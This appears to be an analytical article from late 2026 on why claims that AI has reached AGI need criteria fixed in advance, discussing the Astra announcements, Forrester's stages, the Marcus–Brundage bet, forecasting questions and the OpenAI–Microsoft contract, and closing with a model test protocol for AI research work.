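This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI can't do an analyst's work because it doesn't learn or attend meetings as she does. OpenAI's charter, for instance, requires AI to outperform people at the work and does not mention jobs. But the reply doesn't show that AI that can finish tasks can do a whole profession. Someone has to decide what the agents should follow, notice when two of them contradict each other, and answer for the purchase. If people do these things, the AI has taken over only part of the work, and people still do the rest under a new name.

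Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore compare whole functions instead of employees. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply such a standard to AI research in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone, organised in any way, than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They expect this to happen in 2027, based partly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so by their account it has not happened yet.

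A manufacturer could run a smaller version. For six months, it would send a random half of its research requests to an AI system, set up however its developers liked, and the other half to its analysts. It would compare the two halves on the share of requests that led to a usable answer, serious mistakes and total cost. It would also count every hour people spent on the AI's half, including time spent deciding what to ask, tracking down missing information and resolving contradictions. If the AI's answers were as good as the analysts' and those hours were close to zero, the AI would be doing the department's work, whether or not any part of the system resembled an analyst.

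## Fixing the criterion before the result is known

A comparison like the manufacturer's can still end in an argument. Suppose that after six months the AI has given as many usable answers as the analysts at a third of the cost, but has made four serious mistakes while the analysts made two. Managers who like the system will point to the answers and the savings, and those who don't will point to the mistakes. Nobody can settle the matter, because the company never wrote down how many mistakes it would accept.

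Claims about AGI leave even more room to choose the criterion after the result is known. Suppose there are six reasonable definitions, and a new system has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each. The chance that it meets at least one is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 percent, and the chance that it fails at least one is the same. Someone who chooses the definition afterwards can therefore nearly always reach the verdict she prefers. Real definitions overlap, which lowers both figures, but enthusiasts and sceptics still have many definitions to choose from.

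A good criterion prevents this by stating six things in advance:

- the system, including its harness and how much help people may give it
- the tasks
- the human standard
- the judge
- the date by which the system has to succeed
- the evidence that will count

### The declarations of September 2026

When Greg Brockman presented GPT-6 Astra to journalists in early September, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".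 He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't worked out that way.

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares this to saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of today's features. Bauschard points out that a claim about an era is harder to falsify than a claim about a system. If Astra falls short, a better model next year could still make Brockman look right.

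On September 6, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had made much the same claim in March, but in response to a specific criterion. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, then added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he told investors in August that the AGI milestone was senseless.

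Roytburg (2026) observes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst she interviewed, said that Astra's ability to build one would stay hypothetical until someone saw it happen. Fridman's test is a poor definition of AGI, since a company can succeed with one good product and some luck, but anyone could have checked whether Astra had passed it, whereas in September there was nothing to check.

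The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang obviously did, which is a good reason to want another judge, though it doesn't make him wrong. But Marcus called Astra itself impressive, in a passage quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, and felt vindicated by reports that it builds symbolic models of the world, which he had long argued AI needed.

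Sceptics can leave their criteria open too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a critic who can search for failures without limit will find one in any system. A fairer test would be to write down twenty such tasks now, check that eight-year-olds can do them, and give them to the next model. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. This is a good objection to Brockman's claim, but it applies equally to a confident denial.

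The AGI Society found that neither executive had named a definition, test or threshold, so it listed tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and set Astra's results beside them. The tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test, and newer benchmarks for games, robots and driving. The comparison has large gaps. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

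Most of these tests existed long before Astra, so Brockman and Huang could have named one. The table compares their claims with criteria that other people wrote down.

| Claim or criterion | System | Tasks | Human standard | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | Perhaps Astra | None | None | None | "About this time" |
| Huang, September 2026 | Astra | None | None | None | Already met |
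| Fridman's question, March 2026 | Any AI | Build a company worth $1 billion | None needed | Investors | Within 5 to 20 years |
| Forrester, August 2025 | Any software | Three broad abilities | None | Forrester | 2026 to 2030 |
| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Any AI, but not ten separate systems | Ten tasks, eight required | From ordinary adults to prize winners | A panel both sides accept | End of 2027 |

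### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

In August 2025, Forrester, a technology advisory firm, defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent), with the first between 2026 and 2030. Thirteen months later, Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra had reached the first stage.

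Forrester judged that Astra had built tools, because it wrote its own program libraries while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It had also taught itself, though only for one session and with a harness that preserved its memory. Collaboration was the weakest of the three abilities. Stage one requires only that a system clarify its goals through conversation, but Forrester thought current models did this unreliably. Astra was, by its own count, just over the threshold for two of the three.

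To its credit, Forrester published its criteria early, so its verdict can be checked, but that verdict isn't very secure. Stage one is supposed to fall under the general definition, which requires software to act autonomously and across domains, but a stage-one system works within one domain under close supervision. Astra may therefore fit the stage-one description without meeting the general definition. Forrester also didn't say how reliable collaboration had to be, so "unreliable" could count as a pass. The stage-one description also included carrying out related tasks over several days, which Forrester did not score separately.

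Forrester was also its own judge, and its article ends by inviting clients to book a session about what competent AGI means for them. Its commercial interest is much smaller than Huang's, but an outside judge would have been more convincing here too.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most detailed of these criteria comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if he loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage should have been at least 91 percent confident of winning (20,000/22,000).

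The bet covers most of the six points. It doesn't allow ten separate systems to do the tasks, though it allows some tailoring. AI may use about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of a person's work to succeed at a task. The judges must also consider whether a task is technically feasible, so that AI doesn't fail it merely because nobody has tried it.

No panel has ruled yet. The table gives a provisional assessment for December 2026, based mainly on results described earlier.

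| Task | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | Unclear | Answering questions is much easier to test than laughing at the right moment |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably | Models read long texts well, but the novel must be newer than their training data |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably | Mollick found no major errors in Fable 5.2's website on Auden's course |
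| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Unclear | Astra mastered unfamiliar puzzle games, but those have no time pressure |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear | Models did very badly on GDPx's legal tasks, though its designers chose hard ones |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unclear | AI writes much larger programs, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
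| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown | A long text needs the judgement about what to cut that Fable 5.2 lacked |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown | The same weakness applies |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human involvement | Unclear | The Navier–Stokes proof is important enough, but people directed the agents |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Almost certainly | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours |

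On this assessment, AI has probably met three of the tasks, and five more could be judged either way. Brundage needs eight, so the judges would have to accept all five. A strict judge could count fewer than three. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an online summary of the dispute, reports that Marcus credited Astra with only one or two. Judges can still reach very different verdicts on a criterion fixed two years earlier if it contains words like "reliably", "persuasive" and "Nobel-calibre".

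Discovery is the hardest of the five to judge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and solving a famous problem is not necessarily "paradigm-shifting", which the task also requires. Bauschard describes a more exact test, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Judges could compare the answer with Einstein's. But the test requires training a new model on the much smaller amount of text from before 1910, so the result would be weak evidence about Astra.

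#### Does the list describe AGI?

Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, since hardly any human being could pass. Marcus and Brundage count four tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults, two at the level of experts, and four at the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did all six tasks in the first two groups would still lose. If it could also formalise proofs, it would score seven and still need to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery.

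The list is therefore a bad test of whether AI has reached the level of a well-educated adult. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not agree that fewer would rule it out, so it is unfair to use the list to show that AGI has not arrived.

Forrester also complains that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then switched to the harder list when Astra came out. Marcus wrote both criteria before Astra, so he can't have designed either one to exclude it. But anyone who has published more than one criterion can still choose between them after seeing a result, so they should say in advance which one they will use for which claim.

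Marcus and Brundage handled changes to the list well. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task about proofs, which originally covered any proof in the literature. After Litt discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, they narrowed it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries and set a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20. They also specified that obituaries should match those in *The New York Times*. Clarifications like these are harmless as long as both sides publicly accept them before anyone knows the result.

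### How forecasting questions age

Forecasting websites face the same problem with every question, because they eventually have to declare a winner. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. The forecasters were nearly certain that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030, and gave it a 90 percent chance of formalising proofs. They expected progress on the individual tasks but doubted that AI would manage eight of them in time.

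Precise criteria can go out of date quickly. One example is a Metaculus question, opened in 2020, about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

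These seemed like sensible signs of breadth at the time. But the Loebner Prize contest has ended, so the first test no longer has a standard version. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more, so it may fail the condition even if it is good at mathematics. Few developers have reason to test a new model on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A question like this can stay open long after most people have stopped doubting that AI could pass, because nobody runs the test.

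A companion question on Metaculus has stricter criteria, including assembling a detailed model car. That excludes any system without a robot body, even one that meets every definition of AGI based on work at a computer. Anyone who quotes a forecast date for "AGI" should therefore check what the forecasters were asked.

Narrower questions have been easier to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts and marks them against their wording. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast was wrong, although another OpenAI model solved one nine months after the deadline. If the forecast hadn't specified the date and the model series, people could now argue that McLau was right. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The collection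 marks this "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

Events in 2026 settled at least one forecast with a numerical pass mark. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90 percent chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed at least half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to METR or other public evaluations. By November, METR's results showed recent models reaching that success rate on tasks that take people about a working week. Earlier in the year, the forecast could easily have been hard to score. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above eight hours, but its confidence interval began below eight, so the answer depended on which figure counted. The wording also didn't specify what to do if METR and another evaluator disagreed.

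Conditions that limit human help are particularly easy to overlook when marking a forecast. *hurtling through 2026* discusses a forecast about whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a two-hour visual novel, a simple story game, as good as the worst ones that dozens of people buy on the games store Steam. Two AI models asked to mark the forecast thought it had probably come true, and pointed to games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. They had judged the finished games and overlooked the one-paragraph limit. The writer doubted that the games' makers had used only one paragraph, but suspected that AI could meet the condition in a good harness.

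Ho's dated forecasts about three of his own tasks avoid some of these problems, because he knows what he would accept and will judge the results himself. However, nobody else can check his standard.

The economist Basil Halperin favours using real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, as a sign that no developer can adjust. As Roytburg explains, Halperin's rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10 percent a year, real rates should be near 10 percent, and they are far below that. But this tests whether investors expect an economic boom, not whether a system is general. A company could have AGI in its laboratory before investors knew about it, and a very useful but narrow AI could raise growth.

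### When money depended on the word

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract under which their rights to OpenAI's technology would change if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft received a licence when it invested $1 billion in 2019, but the licence covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter.

This gave the decision to one of the interested parties. OpenAI could gain from an early declaration because it would no longer have to share its most valuable technology, while Microsoft could gain from a late one. The charter's definition was also too vague to settle a dispute between them.

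In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can work with this figure much more easily than with the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success. OpenAI could meet it with a narrow product that sold extremely well, and might not meet it even after building a fully general system if it gave that system away.

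The agreement of October 2025 changed who would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by the company. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier.

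An independent panel was a clear improvement, but the companies did not publish a definition for it to apply. The experts would have had to choose one after seeing the system, with billions of dollars depending on their choice. The fixed dates were more useful because they limited how much either company could lose over a disputed verdict, and a date such as 2032 can be confirmed without a panel.

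In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of what its technology can do. The companies preferred a date and a sum of money to a test of AGI, even though they had lawyers, access to the models and good reason to find a workable test.

The change also matters for the declarations five months later. Bauschard reports that at the launch of Astra, Brockman acknowledged that the contractual trigger no longer existed and described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, but by September 2026 its president could welcome the AGI era without any contractual consequences.

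### A model text

The following text tests the claim "this system does the work of a professional researcher". It doesn't use the term AGI, so people who disagree about definitions can still agree on whether the system passed. The numbers are suggestions, and the parties can change them until the test begins.

1. The claim covers research in economics, public health and machine learning that people do entirely at a computer.
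2. The system is one version of a model with one harness and one group of settings. The developer gives the panel a copy by March 1, 2027 and changes nothing afterwards. The system may use the web, keep notes between projects and spend up to $2,000 on each project.
3. The panel draws 300 projects at random, 100 per field, from those that 12 research organisations start between March and August 2027. Each would take a professional 2 to 20 working days. In 60 of them the client names only a topic, and the researcher has to choose the question. In all of them the client changes one requirement halfway through.
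4. For every project, a professional with at least five years' experience in the field does the same work from the same files, without using AI.
5. People may answer the system's questions with facts that any employee could find out, for up to 15 minutes per project. They may not suggest ideas, correct its work or choose between its drafts.
6. Three experts from other organisations grade both pieces of work without knowing which is which. They receive the data and code and may put five written questions to each author. A piece passes if at least two of the three would use it without sending it back.
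7. The developer names one member of the panel, a critic of the claim names another, and those two choose a third. None of them may have a financial interest in the result.
8. The system succeeds if it meets three conditions. It has at most 11 fewer passes than the professionals. On the 60 projects without a set question, it has at least two thirds as many passes as they do. No more than three of its 300 pieces contain a serious error, such as invented data.
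9. A project that the system doesn't finish counts as a failure. If the graders pass fewer than half of the professionals' pieces, the test is void.
10. The panel publishes every result, prompt, log and cost by December 31, 2027.

The first condition in point 8 allows for chance. Suppose the graders pass 210 of the professionals' 300 pieces, or 70 percent. The system then needs at least 199 passes. If it is as good as the professionals, it will meet the condition about 85 percent of the time. If its true pass rate is ten percentage points lower than theirs, it will meet it about 5 percent of the time. With only 50 projects, a system that tied with the professionals could still have a true pass rate 15 points lower.

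The second condition deals with jaggedness, because without it a system could pass by doing brilliant analysis on the other 240 projects while choosing pointless questions on these 60. The limit on serious errors is less exact, because three errors in 300 projects are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6 percent. A client who would lose a lot of money from one invented figure should ask for a larger test.

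If the average project takes 40 hours at $60 an hour, the professionals' work costs $720,000. Grading costs another $360,000 if each expert spends four hours on each pair at $100 an hour, and the system's budget is capped at $600,000. The total is about $1.7 million, but the organisations were already starting these projects and would have paid for most of the professionals' work anyway.
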